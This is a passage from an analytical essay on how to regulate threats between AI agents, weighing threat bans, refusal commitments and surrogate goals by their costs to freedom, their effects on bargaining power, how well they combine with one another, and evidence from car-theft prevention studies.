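A law against robbery restricts robbers. A time lock on a vault restricts the bank's own clerks, who can't open it for a robber or for a customer in a hurry. A threat ban and a design rule differ in much the same way. Three freedoms are at stake:

- the freedom to act, which includes backing a demand with consequences
- the freedom to choose how to respond to a threat
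- the freedom to decide what an agent values and how it makes decisions

Principals hold these freedoms and exercise them through their agents.

| Freedom | Threat ban | Refusal commitment | Surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| To act | Threateners lose it, and honest agents may avoid hard bargaining | Everyone keeps it | Everyone keeps it |
| To choose a response | Targets keep it | Targets can't pay | Targets must treat surrogate threats like default threats |
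| To decide what an agent values | Developers keep it | Developers must add a lock or a decision theory that leads to refusal | Developers must add a goal, or a policy that imitates one |

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) can impose more than one kind of restriction. For example, Aliceland and Bobbesia gave up raising armies, and they also had to tell their commissions to treat a harmless clash as a loss of 3.

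### The ban as the lighter rule

Under a ban, an agent can have any goal, use any decision method and ask any price, as long as it doesn't make threats. If an agent makes a threat anyway, the target can still give in or refuse.

Threats also take freedom away from others. In *Domination and Subordination*, the political philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) counts a credible threat as interference with a person's choice, alongside removing an option, replacing it with a worse one or misrepresenting it. Before Alice's threat, Bob could keep his $1,000 and the rest of his savings. Afterwards he can keep the $1,000 only by risking all his savings. Pettit holds that the law should secure basic liberties that everybody can exercise at once. Unlike the freedom to trade, the freedom to threaten doesn't meet that condition, so on this view a ban on threats takes away nothing that the law ought to protect.

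But a wide definition of threats would also cover conduct that the law ought to protect. Suppose a union announces a strike unless its members get a raise. With the numbers from the worked example, the raise is worth 10, the strikers would lose 2 in wages, and the employer would lose 30 in output. The announcement fits the definition of a threat, yet Pettit lists organising a strike and filing for divorce among the legal means people can use to protect themselves against someone with power over them.

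Boycotts raise the same problem, since customers give up a product they like to hurt the seller. So does a supplier who writes "pay by Friday or I'll sue" when the lawsuit would cost more than the debt. If the baseline is what normally happens, strikes and boycotts are threats, because workers normally turn up and customers normally buy. If the baseline is what people have a right to, strikes and boycotts aren't threats, provided that workers may withhold their labour and customers their money. The second baseline gives better answers here, but somebody has to list the rights, and people would still disagree about threats made in self-defence.

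Even a good list would leave borderline cases, and agents would avoid them. Suppose an agent could gain 1 from a tough but lawful ultimatum, with a 3% chance that the enforcer mistakes it for a threat and imposes a penalty of 40. The expected penalty is 1.2, so the agent drops the ultimatum.

Enforcing a ban on threats could restrict freedom more than the ban itself. Agents could still think as they like, but they would lose the freedom to bargain in private. Targets that have given in to a threat often have no reason to report it, so an enforcer that wants to find those cases has to monitor negotiations. Suppose that one negotiation in 1,000 contains a threat, and that a monitoring system recognises 90% of threats but also flags 1% of harmless negotiations. Out of 100,000 negotiations, it would catch 90 of the 100 threats and flag 999 harmless cases. About eleven in twelve flagged negotiations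 would be harmless, and the system would have had access to the business secrets in all 100,000.

### The design rule and the people it burdens

Under a design rule, the enforcer inspects the agent instead of its conversations. Inspection has its own drawbacks, but once an agent is certified, its principal can negotiate in private until the next update. Nobody needs permission to send a tough message, either. For example, a union can announce a strike without first finding out whether the enforcer would call it a threat.

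But the strike may achieve nothing. A developer who builds an agent to refuse threats has to define which threats it will refuse. If the rule prescribes a wide definition, every employer's agent will reject every demand backed by a strike. Workers would keep the right to strike but lose most of their reason to use it, although nobody had voted to ban strikes. A wide definition is therefore as dangerous in a design rule as in a ban, and the damage is harder to notice.

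The design rule also puts the burden of compliance on potential victims. In the worked example, an agent that faces one threat a year expects to lose 20 a year, while an agent that faces one threat a century expects to lose 0.2 a year. If compliance costs 1 a year, the second agent's principal pays five times as much as the protection could save. The enforcer can't simply exempt such principals, because threateners would look for agents with exemptions.

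One can ask somebody to fix a problem without blaming them for it. Pettit makes this point about the state, which may be the only body able to correct an injustice it didn't cause. An enforcer could follow the same principle by paying for certification or supplying a free design. If it fined uncertified principals instead, someone who had just lost money to extortion could also face a fine.

Pettit finds a similar danger in the work of Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who thinks the central wrong is being ranked as another person's inferior. As Pettit reads Kolodny, the weaker person can end this relationship by refusing to submit, and so is partly to blame if it continues. Requiring AI agents to be threat-resistant could encourage people to see victims of extortion as partly to blame in the same way.

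### How far a mandate reaches into an agent's values

Requiring a whole population to adopt surrogate goals would involve much more than a small addition to what each agent values. Baumann considers a case in which Alice's relatives also want her to stay alive, so a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. If each relative has adopted a different surrogate goal, a threat against Alice's surrogate goal puts pressure only on her, and the threatener may prefer the death threat.

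His solution is a common scheme that assigns a surrogate to every original goal. Goals that are close together get surrogates that are equally close, so that a surrogate threat affects the same people to the same degree. He also recognizes that agents might cheat, because an agent with a rarer surrogate than the scheme prescribes might receive fewer threats. An enforcer would then have to assign surrogates and stop principals from changing them. To do this well, it would need to know what each principal cares about and how much.

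Other designs would change the agent's original goals. Baumann mentions a proposal by Stuart Armstrong to cut off an agent's utility function at a certain level, so that threats can't keep growing. If the cut-off applies to bad outcomes, the agent treats all disasters past that level as equally bad, even if some are much worse than others. A principal might reasonably object to that even if it deterred some threateners.

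A commitment to refuse threats removes the option of paying, even if it leaves the agent's values unchanged. Suppose a threatener has locked a hospital's patient records and wants 10 for the key, and losing the records would cost the hospital 3,000. Once the threat has arrived, paying would save the hospital 2,990. If the number of threats stays the same, always refusing is better on average than always paying only if fewer than one in 300 threateners withhold the key after a refusal. Refusing might still be right, since a hospital known to pay will attract more threats. But a hospital that chooses to refuse is using its freedom, while a mandate forces refusal on hospitals that would have chosen otherwise.

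The obvious compromise is to let the principal override the agent in an emergency. Threateners would then try to create emergencies.

With a surrogate goal, the hospital can still pay. It gives up the smaller freedom of ignoring a threat that would do it no harm.

### Who gains bargaining power

A commitment to refuse to give in to threats shifts bargaining power from the threatener to the target. Few people would object to this when the threatener is a robber, but if the rule also covers strikes, it shifts power from workers to employers.

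Surrogate goals and SPIs are meant to leave each side's demands unchanged. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants this because higher demands are more likely to clash, and an agent that lowers its demands becomes easier to exploit. In the strike example, the union could threaten to burn 2 units of its members' money instead of stopping the factory. If the employer's agent treated both threats alike, the union would win its raise as often as before, and the employer would lose nothing if negotiations failed.

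An enforcer could therefore require surrogate goals without first deciding whether unions or employers deserve to win. But the rule would also preserve any existing unfairness, because the stronger side would keep its advantage. A body that considers the current distribution of power unjust has less reason to value a rule designed to leave it unchanged.

### Setting a result instead of a design

An enforcer could intrude less by requiring a result and letting developers decide how to achieve it. Regulators call this a performance standard. The usual example is a limit on a factory's emissions, which the owner can meet with any technology. American presidents have favoured such standards for their flexibility. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, President Obama issued an executive order in 2011 telling agencies to use them whenever feasible.

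The standard for AI agents might limit how often they give in to threats. A flat limit of 10% would deter a threatener that demands 10, but one that demanded 100 at the same cost would gain 8.2 on average. To avoid encouraging larger demands, the standard could limit the threatener's expected gain instead.

Both versions of the standard rule out surrogate goals, because an agent with a surrogate goal still concedes half the time in the worked example. The standard would therefore in effect require agents to refuse, even though it seems to leave the method open.

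A limit on harm would leave both options open, so the developer could choose whichever it expects to work. By default, the harm that follows refusals averages 15 per threat. If the enforcer allows 3, an agent that refuses everything meets the limit as long as no more than 10% of the original threats persist. An agent with a surrogate goal meets it by deflecting at least 80% of them.

The limit on harm gives developers the most freedom, but it is also the hardest rule for an enforcer to check before an agent goes into use. An enforcer can count concessions in a laboratory, but the share of threats that persist or get deflected depends on threateners outside the laboratory. Coglianese argues in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that performance-based regulation works only when regulators can be sure of firms' actual performance. Volkswagen evaded an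 American limit on nitrogen oxides for seven years.

Firms can also meet a standard while defeating its purpose. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (Cary Coglianese, The Regulatory Review, 2017) compares this to teaching to the test. For example, an agent could keep its concession rate at zero by paying dangerous neighbours a monthly "consulting fee" before they threatened anything.

He also warns of tunnel vision. American regulators once required medicine containers that children couldn't open. Many adults struggled to open them too, so they left the bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Similarly, agents that never give in could meet a limit on concessions while more threats end in harm. Early air bag tests used dummies the size of an average man, and the air bags that passed put children and smaller adults at greater risk. An enforcer that tested agents only with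 threats against a typical company might likewise approve an agent that fails a small charity.

Nor would flexibility necessarily make the rule popular. Businesses and environmental groups have both sued the US Environmental Protection Agency over its performance standards.

A prescribed design, such as a payment lock built to a published specification, is easier to check. But developers can't adopt a better design until the enforcer changes the specification, and a lock that suits a bank may be useless to a hospital. Food regulators often instead require each processor to identify the hazards in its own production and plan how to control them. A similar rule could require developers to analyse the threats their agents are likely to face. It would leave them a lot of freedom, but they could write an impressive plan and then ignore it.

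### Living under threats nobody has made

An agent can lose freedom even if nobody ever threatens it. Pettit defends an idea of freedom that goes back to the Roman republic and counts a slave with a kind master as unfree. On this view, a person is dominated if somebody else has the power to interfere at will in their important choices, even if that power is never used. In Pettit's example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but chooses not to, so the worker speaks freely only with the employer's permission.

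Suppose a large AI agent could shut down Bob's servers but has never threatened to. Bob's own agent may still sell to it cheaply and avoid competing with it, just in case. A threat ban doesn't help Bob, because the large agent has made no threat.

A commitment to refuse would stop Bob's agent from giving in to threats, so threateners would have little to gain from him. Pettit (2009) contrasts his own view of freedom with one on which people are free if others don't interfere, even if the others keep the power to do so and merely lack the incentive. On that view, the commitment could be enough to make Bob free. By Pettit's standard, Bob is still dominated, because the large agent can do 30 of harm whenever it is willing to lose 2. Bob's agent resembles the defiant person in Kolodny's account, who no longer submits but remains in the other's power.

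A surrogate goal leaves that power in place too, and the threatener can still extract money. A careless design could even give power to agents that had none. If Bob's agent cares about burned money, anyone with 2 to burn can put pressure on him, including agents that could never have reached his servers. The developer can avoid this by having Bob's agent respond only to threateners that could have made the default threat.

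Pettit puts more trust in law. He compares its protection to antibodies, which make a person immune simply by being present in the body. How well the comparison fits a threat ban depends on the penalty. If the chance of detection is 10%, a threatener facing a penalty just above 40 loses about 4 on average. It loses another 2 by carrying out the threat, so it gives up about 6 to do 30 of harm. That penalty deters an agent that wants Bob's 10, but perhaps not one that wants Bob out of business.

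For Pettit, people are protected enough if they can look each other in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to one another because of the other's power to interfere. By this test, backup servers might do more for Bob than either a ban on threats or a commitment not to give in to them, because backups reduce what the large agent can do to him. A design rule could require backup servers.

The test also needs a limit, or everyone would count as dominated by agents that don't exist. Pettit separates the power that an existing agent has over you from the possibility of some agent acquiring such power. The large agent dominates Bob today, but an agent that somebody might build next year doesn't, and Bob should worry about it only as much as its probability warrants. An agent must also know about its power, so one that hasn't discovered it could shut down Bob's servers doesn't yet dominate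 him.

This limit may be less reassuring where agents can read each other's code. A thousand small agents might be able to overwhelm Bob's servers together, though none could do it alone. In Pettit's account, they dominate him as a group only if each knows that the others would back it up. Pettit illustrates this with a café full of hostile racists, each of whom knows that the rest would join in if they told a newcomer to leave. People need time or a shared culture to reach this understanding, but transparent agents might only need to read each other's code.

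### The enforcer's own power

An enforcer strong enough to protect Bob could also dominate him. Pettit says a state shouldn't have the power to confine people to its territory, treat like cases differently, or choose its laws without regard to the citizens' views. A ban that defines threats vaguely invites unequal treatment, especially if the enforcer can search every negotiation for something to punish. An enforcer that stopped agents from moving beyond its reach would also have the power to confine them.

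The main danger of requiring AI agents to resist threats is that the enforcer could choose which threats every agent must refuse and leave its own off the list.

Pettit's remedies include uniform laws, independent courts, and ways for people to elect officials and contest their decisions. People who lose out should have reason to think they had bad luck under a fair procedure, not that the authorities were against them. A developer whose agent fails certification could believe this more easily if the enforcer had published the standard in advance and a court could review the result.

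*The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) argues that this can't work because people powerful enough to resist their government are also powerful enough to dominate any individual. Pettit replies that citizens can check a government through a few established procedures without being able to act together in any way they like. Similarly, drivers avoid collisions by all following the rules of the road, but this doesn't give them a joint plan for attacking cyclists.

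The same reasoning favours an enforcer with a narrow job. One that can only compare payment locks with a published specification has few ways to single anyone out, unlike one that can read all negotiations or approve every agent's goals. Pettit's reply is less reassuring when AI agents represent the citizens who keep the enforcer in check, since those agents might be able to agree on a new joint plan much faster than drivers could.

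## Do the two rules have to be combined?

Each rule takes away some freedom, so an enforcer should impose both only if one isn't enough. Whether one is enough depends on who makes the threats and who receives them.

### Five cases

In the worked example, the target loses an average of 20 per threat. The table shows how much of that loss remains if each measure works as intended. This assumes that the penalty is high enough to deter threats, the refusal commitment is public, and threateners willing to accept the surrogate goal direct all their threats at it.

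| Case | Threat ban | Refusal commitment | Surrogate goal | Useful combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating threatener within the enforcer's reach | 0 | 0 | 5 | Ban and surrogate goal: 0, or 5 if the ban fails |
| Calculating threatener beyond reach | 20 | 0 | 5 | Refusal is enough, and a ban adds nothing |
| Threatener that wrongly expects the target to concede | 0 within reach, 20 beyond it | 30 | 5 | Ban and surrogate goal: 0 within reach, 5 beyond it |
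| Threatener that doesn't mind losses | 20 | 30 | 5, or 20 if it insists on the default threat | Surrogate goal, since a ban deters nothing here |
| Human target, or any other that nobody can redesign | 0 within reach, 20 beyond it | Not available | Not available | Only a ban helps |

A threatener that misjudges its target may still judge the enforcer correctly, so a ban can deter it when the target's refusal to concede doesn't. But the penalty may have to be larger. A threatener that feels sure of a concession expects to gain 10 instead of 4, so with a 10% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 100 to deter it. No penalty will deter a threatener that doesn't mind losses, so the enforcer can stop it only by taking away its means of doing harm.

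Humans are in the last row because nobody can rewrite their goals. Baumann mentions one remote exception, in which a society agrees to instil a somewhat arbitrary goal in its next generation. A person could also put savings under the control of an agent that refuses threats, but a threatener might then demand something the agent doesn't control, such as a password.

### How much a second measure adds

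Suppose AI agents face 100 threats a year, and 70 come from calculating threateners within reach. The other 30 come from either calculating threateners beyond reach or threateners that nothing deters. The table shows the principals' total loss for two ways of dividing those 30.

| Measures in force | 10 beyond reach, 20 that nothing deters | 25 beyond reach, 5 that nothing deters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 2,000 |
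| Ban | 600 | 600 |
| Refusal | 600 | 150 |
| Surrogate goal | 500 | 500 |
| Ban and refusal | 600 | 150 |
| Ban and surrogate goal | 150 | 150 |

The ban adds nothing to refusal in either column, because refusal already deters every threatener that the ban would. It would add something if some threateners within reach misjudged their targets. In the first column, refusal adds nothing to the ban either, and it makes the outcome worse for an enforcer that mainly fears catastrophe, because threateners carry out 15 threats a year under the ban alone but 20 if all targets also refuse. The ban has already removed most of the threateners that refusal would have deterred, and refusal works badly against those that remain.

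A surrogate goal combines better with a ban than with refusal, because it works on the threats that the ban fails to prevent. An agent that refuses every surrogate threat behaves exactly like one whose surrogate goal is a bluff, so threateners would have little reason to believe in the goal. They would go back to default threats, each of which would leave the principal 30 worse off. If threateners did believe in the goal, combining it with refusal would be better than combining it with a ban, because calculating threateners would stay away and the others would burn 2 after each refusal without harming the principal.

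### Compulsory protection against car theft

Nobody has tried either rule on AI agents. Car theft is an indirect comparison, because it is illegal and some governments also require manufacturers to make cars harder to steal.

The European Union required an electronic engine immobiliser in all new passenger cars sold from October 1998. The device blocks the car's electrical circuits when the key isn't in the ignition, so thieves can't hot-wire the car. In *The Engine Immobilizer* (2013), van Ours and Vollaard used this rule as a natural experiment, following thefts of 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. Manufacturers had made the device standard in different models in different years, which helped separate its effect from those of a car's age, its model and the general trend in theft.

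They report a 72% drop in the theft risk of cars with the device and a 26% rise for cars without it. Both figures are differences in logarithms. In ordinary percentages, thieves stole protected cars about half as often as comparable unprotected ones, and thefts of unprotected cars rose by about 30%. The second estimate is so imprecise that the true rise could have been close to zero. The journal version, *The engine immobiliser*, reports an overall reduction of 40% after allowing for thefts that moved to unprotected cars.

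The rule cost 1,700 euros per theft prevented (34 devices at 50 euros each), while van Ours and Vollaard cite estimates that a theft costs society 5,000 to 12,000 euros. The rule also spread the device much faster than the market did in the United States. By 2010, almost 90% of cars in the Netherlands had one, compared with about a third in the United States. Van Ours and Vollaard think the rule was useful mainly because people are bad at protecting themselves against rare events. The same argument would apply to the principals of AI agents if those principals also neglect rare threats.

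Protection worked least well against the most determined thieves. The reduction was about twice as large for small, cheap cars as for the others, and there was no clear effect for executive cars, which thieves had stolen most often. About ten years after the device appeared, some thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. A uniform design lets all attackers work on the same obstacle, and a design rule for AI agents carries the same risk.

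### Why it matters whether protection is visible

A deadbolt protects one house but may send the burglar next door. If burglars can't tell which houses are protected, they have reason to avoid all of them. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, tested this idea on Lojack, a radio transmitter hidden inside a car that police switch on and track when the owner reports a theft. Because thieves can't see it, Lojack doesn't make an individual car less likely to be stolen, and any fall in thefts benefits car owners generally.

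Lojack started in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 American markets by the end of 1994. Ayres and Levitt found that it was associated with a sharp fall in car theft in central cities and a smaller fall in the rest of the state, with little change in other crimes. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives their estimate as one fewer theft a year for every three devices in central cities. Buyers received less than 10% of the total benefit, so too few people bought the device. A mandate could solve the same problem for refusal commitments when threateners can't tell which targets have one.

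Mexico was the opposite case with the same device. From 2002, Ford installed Lojack free in new cars of certain models in certain states, and its dealers advertised which ones. In *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), Gonzalez-Navarro compared thefts across models and states as the programme expanded to 13 models. He concluded that most of the reduction in thefts was offset by more thefts of unprotected cars in neighbouring states. His published version, *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (2013), reports much less displacement. Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, and additional thefts of the same models in states without Lojack offset 18% of that reduction.

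Owners had to pay for the Lojack service after the first year, and only 40% still had it when their cars were three years old. The deterrent effect stayed about the same, according to the earlier version. Thieves knew which models came with Lojack but not which owners had stopped paying.

Lojack, unlike an immobiliser, depends on the law against theft. The arrest rate for thefts of cars with Lojack was three times the rate for other cars, and in Los Angeles alone the police used it to break up 53 workshops that took stolen cars apart. A design rule for AI agents could similarly support a threat ban by requiring a recorder that reports threats to the enforcer.

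Suppose the usual chance of detection is 10%, a recorder raises it to 60%, and one target in five has a recorder. If threateners can't tell which targets have one, the average chance of detection is 20%, and any penalty above 20 protects everyone. If they can tell, they will threaten the four fifths without one unless the penalty exceeds 40. A penalty of 30 would therefore stop all threats if the recorders were hidden, but would only redirect them if the recorders were visible.

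If AI agents visibly commit to refusing threats, threateners could target humans instead. Suppose threateners make 80 threats a year against AI agents and 20 against humans, and a design rule deters all 80. If 18% of those threats moved to humans, the same share that moved in Mexico, humans would face about 34 threats a year instead of 20. The total loss would fall from 2,000 to about 690, but the loss to humans would rise from 400 to about 690. An enforcer that requires agents to refuse threats therefore has an extra reason to ban threats against people.

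A surrogate goal has to be visible to the threatener to work, but this shouldn't redirect threats to other victims, because the threatener still gains 4 from the protected target.

### Where threats differ from theft

A threatener gains nothing unless the target concedes, whereas a thief can take a car without the owner's agreement. Refusal is therefore more powerful than a car lock in one respect, since a target that never concedes removes the whole gain without any physical barrier. But the harm can also be greater when refusal fails to deter a threat. A thief who can't start the engine usually leaves the car behind, while a threatener that meets a refusal may do the full harm.

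Surrogate goals have no counterpart in car theft, because the thief wants the car and won't accept a worthless substitute. A threatener wants its demand met, not to cause harm, so it can accept a substitute that puts the same pressure on the agent.

Threats may also be reported less often than car thefts, because most people notice that their car is gone and have good reason to report it, while a target that has conceded to a threat may prefer to keep quiet. Theft figures are therefore likely to make a ban on threats look easier to enforce than it would be.

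The immobiliser study's closest evidence on threats is about how thieves got keys. A thief who can't hot-wire a car could threaten the driver instead, but carjacking remained very rare in the Netherlands, and thieves who wanted keys usually took them from showrooms, homes, changing rooms or jackets in restaurants. This is mildly reassuring about the risk that protecting against one kind of attack will lead to more threats.

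Theft was a crime throughout these studies, so they show that protection can add a lot to an existing ban, but not how well it would work alone.

### Punishing some threats more than others

A threat ban written in the usual way might not cover surrogate threats. A threatener that announces it will burn its own money isn't threatening to leave the target's principal below any baseline, even though the target's agent may pay to prevent it. One advantage of this gap is that threateners penalized only for default threats have a reason to switch to surrogate threats.

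Penalizing default threats more heavily than surrogate threats could spare principals a concession they would otherwise have to make. In the earlier example, a threatener that suspected a bluff expected 0.3 less from a surrogate threat than from a default threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes that the principal make up the difference by making itself easier to threaten. An enforcer with a 10% chance of detection could get the same result by setting the penalty for default threats a little over 3 higher than the penalty for surrogate threats.

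Leaving surrogate threats unpunished would also fail to deter some threateners whom a wider ban would deter. Suppose 100 threateners have expected gains spread evenly between 0 and 8, and each threat harms its target as much as in the worked example. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty.

| Expected penalty for a default threat | Expected penalty for a surrogate threat | Threats still worth making | Principals' total loss |
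|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 500 to 2,000 |
| 4 | 4 | 50 | 250 to 1,000 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 56 | 281 |
| 4 | 2 | 75 | 375 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 500 |

When the two penalties are equal, the loss depends on which kind of threat the threateners happen to choose. A small difference between the penalties is enough to determine which kind they choose, and it attracts few additional threats. A large difference is wasteful unless threateners have reasons to prefer default threats that the enforcer can't observe, such as lower costs.

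If the enforcer could raise both expected penalties above 8, it would deter everyone in this example and wouldn't need to distinguish between threats. Grading the penalties matters when the enforcer can't raise them that high. For example, a threatener might stand to gain 4, own only 30, and have a 10% chance of being detected. If the enforcer takes everything for either kind of threat, each still brings the threatener an expected 1. If it takes only 25 for a surrogate threat, that threat brings an expected 1.5, so the threatener has a reason to choose the harmless one.

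Agents with surrogate goals might oppose this policy. They count a refused surrogate threat as a loss of 30, so they would want the enforcer to punish it as heavily as a default threat. Baumann notes that agents sharing a surrogate goal might together be powerful enough to prohibit threats against it. That would reduce extortion, but if they made the two penalties equal, threateners would no longer have a reason to switch to surrogate threats. The principals are better placed to set the penalties because they lose only what their agents concede.

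### Which measure should come first

Baumann recommends introducing surrogate goals before measures that make threats less profitable, so that any punishment for those measures falls on something the principal does not value.

The advice fits refusal commitments better than it fits a threat ban. An agent with a surrogate goal may decide for itself whether to adopt a refusal commitment, but the enforcer and its supporters decide whether to introduce a ban, and they don't share the agent's dislike of burned money. Threateners who wanted to stop the ban would threaten what the enforcer and its supporters value, whatever goals their agents had.

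If surrogate goals are the only protection during a year of waiting, and agents face 100 threats in that year, they will hand over 500, which the threateners can spend on becoming harder to punish. But surrogate goals may not work if agents have already made other bargaining commitments, and this risk of lock-out is a reason to accept some of that loss.

An enforcer that took the advice could proceed in three steps:

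1. Ban threats against humans at once, since humans can't have surrogate goals and gain nothing from a delay.
2. Introduce surrogate goals for AI agents, and penalise default threats against them once threateners know what the surrogate goals are.
3. Raise the penalty for surrogate threats towards the penalty for default threats, and let agents add refusal commitments if enough of the remaining threateners would respond to them.

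The order of the last two steps matters because a heavy penalty on surrogate threats at the start would discourage threateners from trying them.

### How the rules can obstruct each other

A threat is a conditional commitment, such as "I will harm you unless you pay." Banning all conditional commitments would spare inspectors from deciding what the right baseline is, but it would also forbid most of the remedies, since refusal commitments, renegotiation programs and Aliceland's promise not to raise an army are all conditional. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a simpler example of a commitment the ban would forbid, in which an agent commits to cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma if and only if the other agent has committed to the same strategy.

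Under a narrower ban, whether a commitment is allowed would depend on what happens when its condition isn't met. Under a refusal commitment, the threatener doesn't get the 10 it demanded, but it keeps everything it had before, so the ban should allow the commitment. The ban should also allow an agent to withhold cooperation from a partner that won't cooperate, unless the partner had a right to that cooperation.

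Renegotiation programs are harder to classify because they can contain a threat. In the doomsday example, agent B would use its device against anyone who refused its demand and wouldn't renegotiate. A ban should cover this threat. But if B faced the same penalty with or without the renegotiation clause, the ban would give it no reason to include the clause, which prevents doomsday when the other side also renegotiates. If the enforcer can't deter the threat itself, it could reduce the penalty for programs that contain such a clause, just as it could for surrogate threats.

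Refusal also makes the ban easier to enforce, because more evidence reaches the enforcer. In the earlier example, secret concessions raised the penalty needed from 40 to 80. If every target refuses, the enforcer catches 10% of the threats that still occur, so a penalty above 40 is enough to deter a threatener that doesn't know about the refusals and expects the usual gain of 4.

Surrogate goals can make a ban on threats harder to enforce. Agents still concede in secret, and when an agent refuses a threat against its surrogate goal, its principal isn't harmed and so has no reason to complain. The enforcer could require agents to report every threat they receive, but it would have to check that they did, which raises the same problems of proof.

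### When one rule would be enough

A ban alone would be enough if it reached every agent able to make serious threats, if those agents had enough to lose, and if enough threats were discovered, including those where the target gave in. In the worked example, the ban would have to deter at least three quarters of threats to do as well as a perfect surrogate goal.

Refusal alone would be enough if developers could build it into every likely target, and nearly all threateners knew about it and cared about their losses. Developers can't build it into humans, so refusal alone could never be enough where threateners are interested in targeting humans.

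A surrogate goal alone would be enough for an enforcer that cares only about preventing harm and can tolerate continued extortion. It works only if threateners understand the goal, believe it is genuine and don't insist on the default threat.

These conditions become much stricter when the harm is very large. Suppose the harm is 3,000 instead of 30, and half of all targets still concede. Without any rule, targets lose an average of 1,505 per threat.

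| Measures in force | Average loss per original threat |
|---|---|
| Ban that deters 99% of threats | 15 |
| Surrogate goal that deflects 99% of threats | 20 |
| Both | 0.2 |

Either the ban or the surrogate goal alone leaves a loss greater than the original demand of 10. Together they remove almost all of the loss, because a threat does serious harm only if both fail. This calculation assumes that the two fail independently. They may not, since a threatener determined to hurt the target as an end in itself will ignore both the penalty and the substitute. Against such a threatener, a target needs defences that limit the harm itself, such as Bob's backup servers.
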